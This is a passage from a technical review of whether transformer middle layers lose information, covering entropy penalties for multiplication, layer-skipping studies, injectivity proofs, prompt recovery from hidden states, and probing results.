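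The Jacobian also describes only tiny changes, whereas replacing one token with another is a large jump. Suppose a function rises steeply from 0 to 1 halfway between the embeddings of two tokens and is flat everywhere else. A tiny change at either embedding has no effect, but the output still identifies the token perfectly. The sensitive directions can also vary with the text, so each text could have only seven strong directions while the outputs for many texts together spread over hundreds.

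The method also leaves out communication between tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts ran an isolated copy of each layer on the last token's vector alone, so the token could attend only to itself. Every head therefore copies from that token at full strength, including heads that would normally attend to the first token and add almost nothing. The product's singular values could be quite different in the full model.

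The study shows that training makes the middle layers far more sensitive to some small changes than to others. The same result would be expected if these layers were useful filters, because a filter should respond weakly to irrelevant variation. To show harm, a study would have to find that the layers respond weakly to something the model needs.

### Raising entropy to improve arithmetic

In *Seq-VCR*, Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) changed how models train to try to show that compression is harmful. They argued that low entropy in the middle layers prevents a model from storing intermediate results, such as the digits it must carry in a multiplication. Arefin also co-authored *Layer by Layer*, which interprets low entropy as the filtering of noise.

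Their method adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For each position in the sequence, it compares the vectors from a batch of different texts:

penalty = λ1 × max(0, 1 − sk) + λ2 × (the sum of ckj² over all other coordinates j)

averaged over coordinates k and positions. Here sk is approximately the standard deviation of coordinate k, ckj is its covariance with coordinate j, and the two λ are weights. The first term discourages coordinates that barely vary, and the second discourages coordinates that vary together. The penalty therefore spreads out different texts, while the entropy that Arefin and colleagues use to diagnose collapse describes the tokens within one text. In practice, the penalty raised that entropy too.

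They also inserted pause tokens, which are dummy tokens between the question and the answer that give the model more positions at which to compute. The main test was multiplication with a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small.

| Training | Four-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25% | 0% |
| Two pause tokens | 28% | 0% |
| Penalty | 52% | 0% |
| Penalty and two pause tokens | 99.2% | 99.5% |
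| Written-out steps | 100% | 100% |

Combining the two produced a large gain. With the penalty alone, entropy rose but the model solved none of the five-digit problems, so higher entropy was not enough. The model solved them all without the penalty by writing out its steps, so the penalty is not necessary when the model can store its intermediate results as text.

The method is meant to change the middle layers, but by default Arefin and colleagues apply the penalty to a learned projection of the final layer. With pause tokens, the penalty also worked at the first and next-to-last layers but not at the layers between them, although they note that those layers might need other settings. Middle-layer entropy and accuracy both rose, but one may not have caused the other. The penalty could have made a good solution easier to find during training, with higher entropy as a side effect. The training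 curves fit this explanation, because the loss falls suddenly in the runs that solve the task.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining a transformer that learned to multiply through implicit chain-of-thought, a method that trains a model to do written-out steps internally. This transformer had learned the links between distant digits that multiplication requires. The paper concludes that standard training does not encourage models to find these links. If so, models usually fail at multiplication at least partly because of how they are trained, not because of a fixed limit on what their middle layers can hold.

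Arefin and colleagues got a similar result with the more recent Llama 3.2 1B. Accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from 0% to 97.4%, and average entropy rose by 10 to 20%. They label this run only with the name of the penalty, so it is unclear whether it also used pause tokens. On GSM8K math word problems, the penalty and pause tokens together raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy only from 19.1% to 20.2%, compared with 43.7% when the model wrote out its steps. When they trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on web text, the penalty increased entropy by 3 to 5% without noticeably changing perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text.

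*You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) gives attention access to representations from several earlier layers, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 14.0% to 16.7% after fine-tuning. The value vectors that attention copies also collapsed less, but the paper cautions that this does not prove that the residual stream improves throughout. *Force without transmission* found that penalties on the representation did not repair collapsed networks because almost none of their training signal reached the attention weights responsible for the collapse. Those networks had weakened skip connections, so the same explanation may not apply to GPT-2's middle layers.

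### How much the later layers add

Depth is also a form of capacity. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems.

Csordás and colleagues first compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the residual stream. The relative size of the updates drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. At about the same point, the updates change from mostly opposing the existing stream to mostly reinforcing it. Csordás and colleagues interpret the opposing updates, which occur in most of the first half, as erasing features. This erasure could lose information, but it could also cancel a component that all the tokens share.

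Next, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. But the later layers mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the next token. When they skipped layers only at earlier positions, the second half had almost no effect on later positions, apart from some layers near the top.

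Csordás and colleagues explain this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer to get the prediction at that point. From about the middle of the network, these predictions quickly become more like the final one. The later layers therefore seem to refine the current prediction instead of preparing results for other tokens to use. This refinement is useful for a language model, but they consider it a wasteful use of half the network because most tasks depend only on the few most likely tokens.

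The important layers were no further up the stack for harder math problems, or for factual questions with more steps, so the model did not seem to use more depth on harder problems. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. This is weaker evidence than the results of skipping layers, because a linear map can miss new computations that account for little of the activations' size.

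The architecture does not make this pattern inevitable. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on math problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The effect was stronger when the models were not trained to predict the question, which is often unpredictable.

Similarity between layers is a less reliable sign of waste. If every layer adds a perpendicular update of equal length, the streams after 40 and 41 layers still have a cosine similarity of 0.988, because they share 40 updates. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out what this means for a measure of distinct layers:

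effective depth = L / (1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − k/L) ρ(k) for k from 1 to L − 1)

where ρ(k) is the average similarity between layers that are k apart. The result is L if the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With perpendicular updates, it is 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 for a 32-layer model. An effective depth below 2 can therefore occur even when every layer adds something completely new.

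Fifteen of the 16 models that Gahtan and colleagues measured fall below even this reference value, by 20 to 44%. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also falls below it once all token vectors are scaled to the same length. The researchers attribute most of the gap to updates that resemble one another, and warn against treating the gap as proof that layers are unused. Their argument weakens claims based on similarity, but not the layer-skipping results, which measure how skipping a layer affects later computations.

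The evidence for wasted depth does not imply wasted width. The drop in update size comes near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, whereas low entropy begins much earlier in many models. Csordás and colleagues suggest that width may be an important bottleneck, because the residual stream must hold all the inputs of layers that work independently at the same time. That is nearly the opposite of the claim that the middle layers have spare dimensions. Researchers can test that claim more directly by training models with narrower middle layers.

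## Whether the input can still be recovered

If the middle layers discard information about the text, some different texts should become impossible to tell apart there. The information bottleneck discards information by merging inputs in this way. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, argues that such mergers almost never happen. It proves that, in exact arithmetic, a decoder-only transformer is almost certain to give every possible prompt its own last-token vector after the final layer.

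The result also applies to the middle layers, because two prompts with the same representation matrix (one row per token) at any layer would also have the same final vector. In exact arithmetic, every layer's matrix therefore keeps all the information about the prompt, however narrow it looks.

### Why collisions are so improbable

The proof holds the prompts fixed and asks which weights would make two of them collide.

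1. Every part of the network is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series gives its exact value. Polynomials, exponentials and softmax have this property, and so do sums, products and compositions of analytic functions. The last-token vector r is therefore an analytic function of θ, the list of all the weights.
2. For two prompts s and s′, let h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|². The prompts collide where h is zero. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve has no area.
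3. Some weights do separate the prompts, so h is not zero everywhere. If the last tokens differ, the network can pass their embeddings through unchanged. If the first difference comes earlier, an attention head can copy information from that position to the last one.
4. A finite vocabulary and a finite context length allow only finitely many pairs of prompts, so all their collision sets together still have measure zero. Random starting weights from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing there.
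5. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. It multiplies small volumes by |det(I − ηH)|, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If this factor is nonzero almost everywhere, training cannot press a region with positive volume into the collision set.

The determinant in step 5 is analytic too, so one point where it isn't zero is enough. When all the weights are zero, it equals (1 − η²c²)^d, where η is the step size, d is the width of the model, and c is the distance between the target distribution and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Since c is always below 1, this value is nonzero for any η between 0 and 1.

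A model with a single weight w shows why the functions have to be analytic. If two prompts produce the outputs w and w², the outputs are equal only at w = 0 and w = 1, and a random weight will practically never be either. But if they produce max(0, w) and max(0, 2w), the outputs are equal at every negative w, which is half of all possible weights. These outputs use ReLU, which is not analytic at zero. A large ReLU network may still give every prompt a different output, but this proof doesn't establish that.

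### Activation functions, optimisers and precision

Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known language models and found that all of them use analytic activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU. But at least seven of the 18, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a tiny change in the weights can send a token to a different expert, so the network as a whole is not analytic.

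The theorem covers gradient descent and its stochastic versions, with any choice of training batches. It does not cover Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which rescales each update using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, proved the part of the argument about training steps for a wider range of networks, including some with ReLU, and for almost all step sizes. Their proof is also limited to gradient descent and its stochastic versions, and other optimisers would need modified proofs. They expect the extension to networks with skip connections to be routine.

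Von Strauss, in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, argues that the injectivity result also holds for Adam if its running averages are treated as extra variables alongside the weights. The argument requires the weights and averages together to start from a continuous distribution, but Adam normally starts its averages at exactly zero. This gap can probably be closed, because Adam would have to move the weights onto an extremely thin set to cause a collision. For now, injectivity after training with Adam is plausible but unproved. Von Strauss also excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in training large models.

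Precision is the most serious limitation. The theorem assumes numbers with unlimited digits, and it fails at finite precision because a single stored vector can't identify every long prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so a last-token vector in a 16-bit format has at most 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are vectors, so some prompts must share one, and the model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all of these possible prompts are gibberish, and the count does not apply to the full representation matrix, which gains a row with every token.

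### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs, in GPT-2, Gemma 3 and four other models. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts in the four other models.

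| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest of these distances is a thousand times the threshold. The closest pairs the researchers inspected were nearly identical pieces of code, often differing only in the number of blank lines at the end.

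They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they tested as many as 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collisions. Any search can cover only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but this one focused on those where collisions seemed most likely.

In a test that bears more directly on the information bottleneck, the researchers put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is always "dog", so a representation that kept only what predicts the next token could merge all 10,000 prompts. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest representations were 0.733 apart, so the model had not discarded the passages, although they could still matter for predicting the words after "dog".

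### Distance relative to vector length

The distances in the table grow with depth, but the vectors also get longer, so the later layers may not separate prompts any better.

Von Strauss corrected for this in Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from film reviews and web pages. For each prompt, von Strauss measured the distance to its nearest neighbour, then took the 1st percentile of these distances. This value grew with depth, but it stayed roughly the same throughout the network when divided by the average vector length in each layer. The later layers therefore mostly scale up all the vectors together. The middle layers do not crowd the prompts together, at least by this measure.

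Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch. The corrected distance in its last layer stayed near 0.2 throughout, so training did not noticeably push prompts towards collisions.

One of the other measures, the distance between two vectors divided by the number of positions at which their prompts have different tokens, does decline as prompts get longer. Two unrelated texts differ at most positions, so the divisor grows with length and the measure falls even if the vectors stay equally far apart. Von Strauss instead reads the decline as a sign that long prompts come closer to colliding, but the corrected nearest-neighbour distance was fairly stable across prompt lengths, which supports the simpler explanation. Neither result rules out that special long prompts converge, such as the runs of repeated digits that Barbero and colleagues studied.

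### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

If different prompts always have different vectors, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT. It needs the model's weights and the residual stream vectors at every position in one layer.

SIPIT relies on causal attention. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, and the vector at position 2 depends only on the first two tokens. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the unknown prompt is "a b". The table uses made-up vectors with two coordinates.

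| Position | Observed vector | If the token is a | If it is b | If it is c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2, after a | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.2) |

At position 1, SIPIT runs the model on each candidate and finds that only "a" produces the observed vector. It then keeps "a" as the first token, tries all three candidates at position 2, and finds that only "b" matches. This takes at most six checks, a limit that grows in proportion to prompt length. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the limit is about a million checks, whereas there are about 10^94 possible prompts.

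In practice SIPIT needs far fewer checks. It treats the unknown token's embedding as a freely adjustable vector, uses gradients to reduce the mismatch, and tries the real tokens nearest to the resulting vector first. With Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token on average.

The inversion algorithm recovered every token of 100 prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, including some prompts made of random tokens. Each prompt had 20 tokens and took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when the algorithm tried candidates in random order. For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. Checking a candidate takes more computation in a deep layer because the model has to run through more layers, but the researchers think the search there may need fewer attempts.

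These results show that the representation matrix still identifies the text, so the layer as a whole has not lost it. This is less surprising given that each token's embedding enters its own row of the residual stream and skip connections carry it to later layers. SIPIT only has to work out which token produced each row, given the tokens before it. Recovering an entire prompt from the last row alone would be a much harder test. The theorem implies that this is possible in exact arithmetic, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

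### When the search fails

Other methods recover prompts less reliably, which could look like evidence of lost information. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also worked through the prompt one token at a time, using the last-layer vectors of GPT-2 Small at every position. They adjusted a free embedding until it nearly reproduced the observed vector, and only then looked for a matching real token among the nearest candidates.

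| Text | Maximum steps | Candidates | 10-token prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10% |
| Web pages | 600 | 100 | 35% |
| Web pages | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| Web pages | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

Most errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens are close together, so a small inaccuracy in the search leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and numbers were easier to recover. The best setting uses 10,000 candidates, a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so it succeeds partly by brute force.

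These failures came from the search. With the right tokens, the model reproduced the observed vectors almost perfectly, while a wrong token left a much larger error. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of the new method recovered 96 at 30.6 seconds per token.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tried to recover all the tokens at once. (The lead author is Tian Dong, not the Yihe Dong of the rank-collapse proof.) They adjusted a sequence of input vectors until the chosen layer's output matched the output for the original prompt, then replaced each vector with the nearest token. For deeper layers, they limited the search to combinations of a set of basis vectors taken from the embedding matrix, which made the search more stable. The table gives their results for 479 short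 prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat. The F1 score measures how well the recovered tokens match the original ones, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Layer (of 32) | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

The F1 score dips at the middle layer, layer 16, and recovers by layer 24, much like matrix-based entropy in a compression valley. The dip must come from the search, because layer 24 computes its representation from layer 16's and so cannot contain more information about the prompt than layer 16 does. Dong and colleagues also suspect the search, because it stopped improving after 20,000 steps at layer 16 but improved until about step 30,000 at layer 24. The low score at layer 32 could also reflect a harder search, since SIPIT recovers prompts perfectly from GPT-2's last layer.

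The method also works on long prompts, though it recovered none of them without errors. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it recovered a 4,112-token medical question with an F1 score of 86.9.

### Noise and coarser rounding

Noise makes recovery harder only when it is large compared with the distances between vectors. Suppose the vectors for the two closest prompts are a distance m apart, and noise moves each vector by at most r. The vectors remain at least m − 2r apart, so they cannot meet if r is below m/2. Von Strauss proved that this limit is exact, since noise of size m/2 can move both vectors to the point halfway between them. SIPIT has a similar guarantee, where m is the smallest distance between the vectors that different candidate tokens would produce.

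This limit describes the worst-case noise. Random noise is much less harmful in a high-dimensional space because little of it points from one vector towards the other. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the guarantee ends at 0.0645, half the smallest measured distance of 0.129. But random noise of length 1, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, typically moves a vector by only about 1/64 (0.016) along any one direction. A decoder that picks the nearest candidate would therefore usually still choose correctly between the closest two prompts.

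Rounding every coordinate to a grid with spacing δ moves a vector by at most δ√d / 2, so different prompts stay distinct whenever δ < m/√d. In the 4-bit test described earlier, von Strauss counted 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The largest value in each layer set the grid spacing for all coordinates, so a single outlier could make the rounding much coarser for all the other coordinates. Setting the spacing separately for each coordinate might cause fewer collisions.

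Nikolaou and colleagues also tested models with weights rounded to 4 bits. They found no collisions, and SIPIT still recovered every token. But a model with rounded weights can still compute its vectors at higher precision. If SIPIT also used the rounded weights to test its candidates, the right candidate would reproduce the same rounding effects, so we may learn little from this result about how much noise SIPIT can tolerate.

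Dong and colleagues tested whether noise could protect users' privacy, using quantisation, dropout (randomly setting some values to zero), noisy input embeddings, and noise designed to give a formal privacy guarantee. None of these fully prevented recovery of the input. Their method for attackers without access to the weights trains a separate model to translate internal vectors back into text. It remained effective unless the noise also badly damaged the language model's output.

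### Why injectivity is a weak guarantee

The theorem rules out two prompts having exactly the same vector, but it sets no minimum distance between vectors. Two vectors that differ by only 10^−100 still satisfy it. It also holds for untrained networks, so it is not evidence about what a model has learned to keep. Even if a layer projected each vector onto a random direction, leaving a single number, any finite set of distinct vectors would almost certainly stay distinct.

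Real models have less room. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so 1.000 and 1.001 both become 1.

Two vectors are much less likely to round to exactly the same values when they have thousands of coordinates. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates scattered between 1 and 2, and a second vector is larger by 0.001 in each. In bfloat16, most pairs of coordinates round to the same number, but about one pair in eight falls on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so around 500 coordinates still differ. This helps explain why von Strauss found no identical vectors in models running in bfloat16. A difference that survives rounding can still be too small or scattered for later layers to use.

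A layer can also be injective in theory, have a low effective rank and lose information when a computer stores it. Take the earlier example of four equally likely prompts, two wordings of a question about Paris and two of a question about Rome. Suppose a layer gives them these last-token vectors:

| Prompt | Exact vector | Stored in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, first wording | (100, 1.000) | (100, 1) |
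| Paris, second wording | (100, 1.001) | (100, 1) |
| Rome, first wording | (100, 2.000) | (100, 2) |
| Rome, second wording | (100, 2.001) | (100, 2) |

The exact vectors are different, so they carry the full 2 bits about the prompt, but they are nearly parallel. Their effective rank is about 1.0003, computed from the scaled squared singular values of a matrix with one row per prompt. Rounding merges the two wordings of each question and leaves 1 bit, which is enough to identify the answer. This loss is desirable under the information bottleneck principle. A coarse measure like the one Conklin and colleagues used could register such a loss even before rounding, when the exact vectors still carry all the information.

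Rounding removes half of the information about the prompt but leaves the effective rank at about 1.0003. The answer can still be recovered only because the two wordings of each question were close together. If each close pair had contained one question about Paris and one about Rome, rounding would have destroyed all the information about the answer, and the effective rank would have been the same.

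## Whether the middle layers keep what prediction needs

In exact arithmetic, the middle layers' activations almost certainly uniquely determine the prompt, but the later layers may be unable to use all the information in them. A layer can also harmlessly lose information that no prediction needs. Telling these cases apart requires measuring what a particular decoder can extract.

### Usable information

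Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define such a measure. It starts from a chosen class V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. For a representation Z and a target Y, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that decoders in the class can reach:

H_V(Y | Z) = the minimum, over decoders f in V, of the average of −log f(Y | Z)

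Here f(Y | Z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that ignore Z. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

It cannot be negative, because every class must include decoders that ignore Z. If V contains all possible decoders, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose a layer contains two random bits, A and B, and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two bits determine the target, so the mutual information between the layer and the target is 1 bit. The usual linear probe, logistic regression, turns a weighted sum of A and B into a probability. A positive weight on A helps when B is 0 and hurts when B is 1. The best probe of this type sets both weights to zero and gives each answer a probability of 50%, so the information it can use is zero.

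Now suppose the next layer computes h = max(0, A + B − 1).

| A | B | h | A + B − 2h | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target is now a weighted sum of A, B and h, so a linear probe can get arbitrarily close to the full bit. Usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information has stayed the same. Accuracy differs from both measures, because even in the first layer, where usable information is 0, a linear rule that outputs 1 unless both bits are 0 gets three of the four cases right.

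The layers above a cut are also a decoder, and their average loss is the model's own prediction loss, L. If Y is the true next token and X(l) is the whole representation matrix at layer l, then

I(X(l); Y) ≥ H(Y) − L

at every layer. If the next token has an entropy of 10 bits and the model's loss is 3 bits, every layer's matrix contains at least 7 bits about that token. The middle layers could therefore only have lost information that would have made the model's predictions better.

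A model can also compute information too late to use it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that require two facts in sequence. Models sometimes retrieve the first fact so late that too few layers remain to look up the second. Feeding the vector from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of these failures, so the vector contained useful information that the remaining layers could not use.

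### A peak in predictive information

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, tried to measure how much each layer reveals about the next token. Their method, InfoRidge, works as follows:

1. For each prompt, take the last token's vector at one layer and the embedding of the correct next token. Scale both to length one.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of prompts as exp(−distance² / 2), once from the layer's vectors and once from the embeddings. This gives two square tables.
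3. Scale each table so that its eigenvalues sum to one, and take the entropy of the eigenvalues. This gives H(Z) for the layer and H(Y) for the next token.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and repeat step 3 to get a joint entropy, H(Z, Y). The estimate is H(Z) + H(Y) − H(Z, Y).

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-2 models, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that included family relationships, commonsense questions and arithmetic. Each estimate used 50 to 100 test prompts. In most cases the estimate rose through the early and middle layers, peaked in the upper-middle layers and then declined. They call the peak a generalization ridge and argue that the layers after it increasingly memorise the training data.

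In the arithmetic task, the model receives nine terms of a sequence and has to give the tenth. One such sequence is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 0, 2, 4, which counts up in twos and wraps around at 13. Each term comes with a random number that the model should ignore. All training sequences wrapped around at 13, but some test sequences wrapped around at other numbers. The table shows GPT-2 Small's accuracy when the answer is taken directly from each layer.

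| Layer (of 12) | Estimate | Accuracy, wrapping at 13 | Accuracy, other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.13 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 40.7% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41.4% |

The mutual information estimate halves between layers 11 and 12, yet the model still gets every familiar sequence right. If the model can always get the right answer from a vector, that vector contains all the information about the answer, so the true mutual information did not fall for these sequences. The memorisation account also doesn't fit the timing, because accuracy on unfamiliar sequences drops mainly between layers 10 and 11, where the estimate doesn't change.

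Chang and colleagues measured only the last token's row, which can gain information through attention, so the early rise does not violate the data processing inequality. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar rise in Llama 3.2-1B, where the estimated entropy of the vectors at a fixed position increased with depth.

The InfoRidge estimate can fall even when no information is lost. Suppose there are two equally likely answers with perpendicular embeddings, and all prompts with the same answer have the same vector. The true mutual information is 0.69 nats. The estimate is 0.56 if the two prompt vectors are perpendicular, but only 0.11 if their cosine similarity is 0.95. The last layer of GPT-2 may just make the vectors for prompts with different answers point in more similar directions.

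The link to memorisation is also hard to test with this estimate. When Chang and colleagues overtrained Llama on commonsense questions, the estimate rose in the last layers, and they interpreted that as memorisation too. Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the last layers are specialised. They froze the model's weights and trained only a multiplier for each layer's update. The multipliers for the last layers were smaller when trained on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

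The number of layers also affects where the estimate peaks. On the family relationships task, the estimate rose all the way to the output in a GPT-2 Small cut down to 8 layers, but with 9 layers a shallow peak appeared before the output.

Little of this suggests a loss in the middle of the network, since the estimate usually peaks later. The exception is a summarisation test, in which it peaked in the early-to-intermediate layers. The target in that test was the entire reference summary, and the model does not need most of that summary to predict its next token.

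### Two decoders, two depth profiles

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared decoders on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix, while the tuned lens first applies a linear map with an added constant, learned separately for each layer. Linear probes are new classifiers trained on the correct answers.

| Decoder | What it assumes | Accuracy by depth |
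|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The layer encodes its prediction as the last layer does | Flat until about 40–60%, then a sharp rise |
| Tuned lens | One linear map can translate the layer into the last layer's form | Much the same |
| Linear probe | A linear classifier can separate the answers | Peak at 25–75%, then a decline |

The logit lens alone would suggest that the first half of the network has almost no information about the answers, and the probes alone would suggest that the last layers lose it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that the compressed middle layers suit classification, while generating text requires the later layers to refine the representation.

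That is plausible, but neither curve shows where information disappears. The logit lens can miss a prediction that is present in another form. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B, layers 0 to 6 mostly decode to the current input token and layers 21 to 26 to the next token. Because what a position represents changes across layers, the output matrix is a poor decoder for much of the network.

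In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) measured how much a better decoder helps. The table shows how often a prediction taken from a middle block of Mistral 7B matched the full model's top choice.

| Block (numbered 0 to 31) | Model's own output head | Trained output head |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

At block 15, the model's own head missed most of the predictions that the trained head could recover. The trained heads were fitted on only about 8,000 tokens. With 866,000 tokens and longer training, agreement reached 35 to 53% across three models. Even then, a head's failure to recover a prediction would not prove that the information was missing, because each head applies a linear map to a single position, while the remaining blocks can combine features nonlinearly and retrieve information from other positions.

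Linear probes have different weaknesses. They learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up features that the model never uses. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained every probe for a single pass through the data at the same learning rate, although vector lengths vary greatly with depth, so part of the late decline could come from how well the probes trained. A late layer can also encode an answer in a form that suits the output matrix but is harder for a probe to learn.

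### The erasure of token identity

The middle layers might discard the exact wording. Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into four pieces, none of which means "north" or "east", so the model has to assemble the word's meaning from them. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that at the last token of such words and of names, information about the current and previous tokens fades rapidly in the early layers. They used this fading to identify which groups of tokens the model treats as single units.

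*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tracked token identity across whole networks, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. Linear probes identified the current token easily in the first layers and least well around the middle. Their accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the output.

With causal attention, earlier positions can't see the current token. If the earlier text is held fixed, the token's vector at one layer therefore depends only on its own vector at the layer below. If the middle layers had destroyed the token's identity, later layers could only guess it from the context. Since the identity becomes readable again in later layers, the dip must largely reflect information that is present but hard for a linear probe to read. This agrees with the exact recovery of prompts described earlier.

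The same study found that meaning was also hard to extract from the middle layers. Each test compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used similar words but meant something else. With averaged token vectors, the paraphrase was often harder to identify around mid-depth than in earlier or later layers. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped around mid-depth, while reranking scores barely changed with depth.

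This conflicts with Skean and colleagues' finding that middle layers did best on 32 embedding tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found a mid-depth peak when they repeated those tasks with larger models. The studies used mostly different models, and it is unclear which difference matters. One embedding model with full attention showed a similar dip while its entropy stayed roughly constant, so a layer can become harder to decode without becoming narrower.

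Other evidence suggests that the middle layers reduce differences in surface form. *TokDrift* (2025) compared pieces of code before and after small rewrites that changed how the text split into tokens. The vectors for the two versions were usually most alike in the middle layers and less alike at the output. Part of that similarity could come from a strong direction that all the vectors share. And since the vectors diverged later, the middle layers had not erased every difference between the two versions.

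*TIDE* proposes supplying each token's identity again at every layer through separate memory blocks. This could help even if the residual stream never loses the identity, because later layers would no longer have to separate it from the other information in the stream.

### Information the answer does not need

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models that accept both images and text discard information irrelevant to the answer, as the information bottleneck predicts. They showed each model an image and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a particular object. They then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image.

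The probes used either the residual stream at the point where the model answers or the final scores for possible answer tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. L is the number of layers, which is between 33 and 41 in the three models. The last column uses several hundred scores.

| Fact about the image | Uninformed baseline | Best layer | Top 2 scores | Top 2L scores | Largest set of scores |
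|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the object in the question | 50% | 89% | 56% | 81% | 87% |
| Whether a photo contains a person, when the question is about something else | 50% | 94% | 50% | 73% | 92% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.27 | 0.84 |

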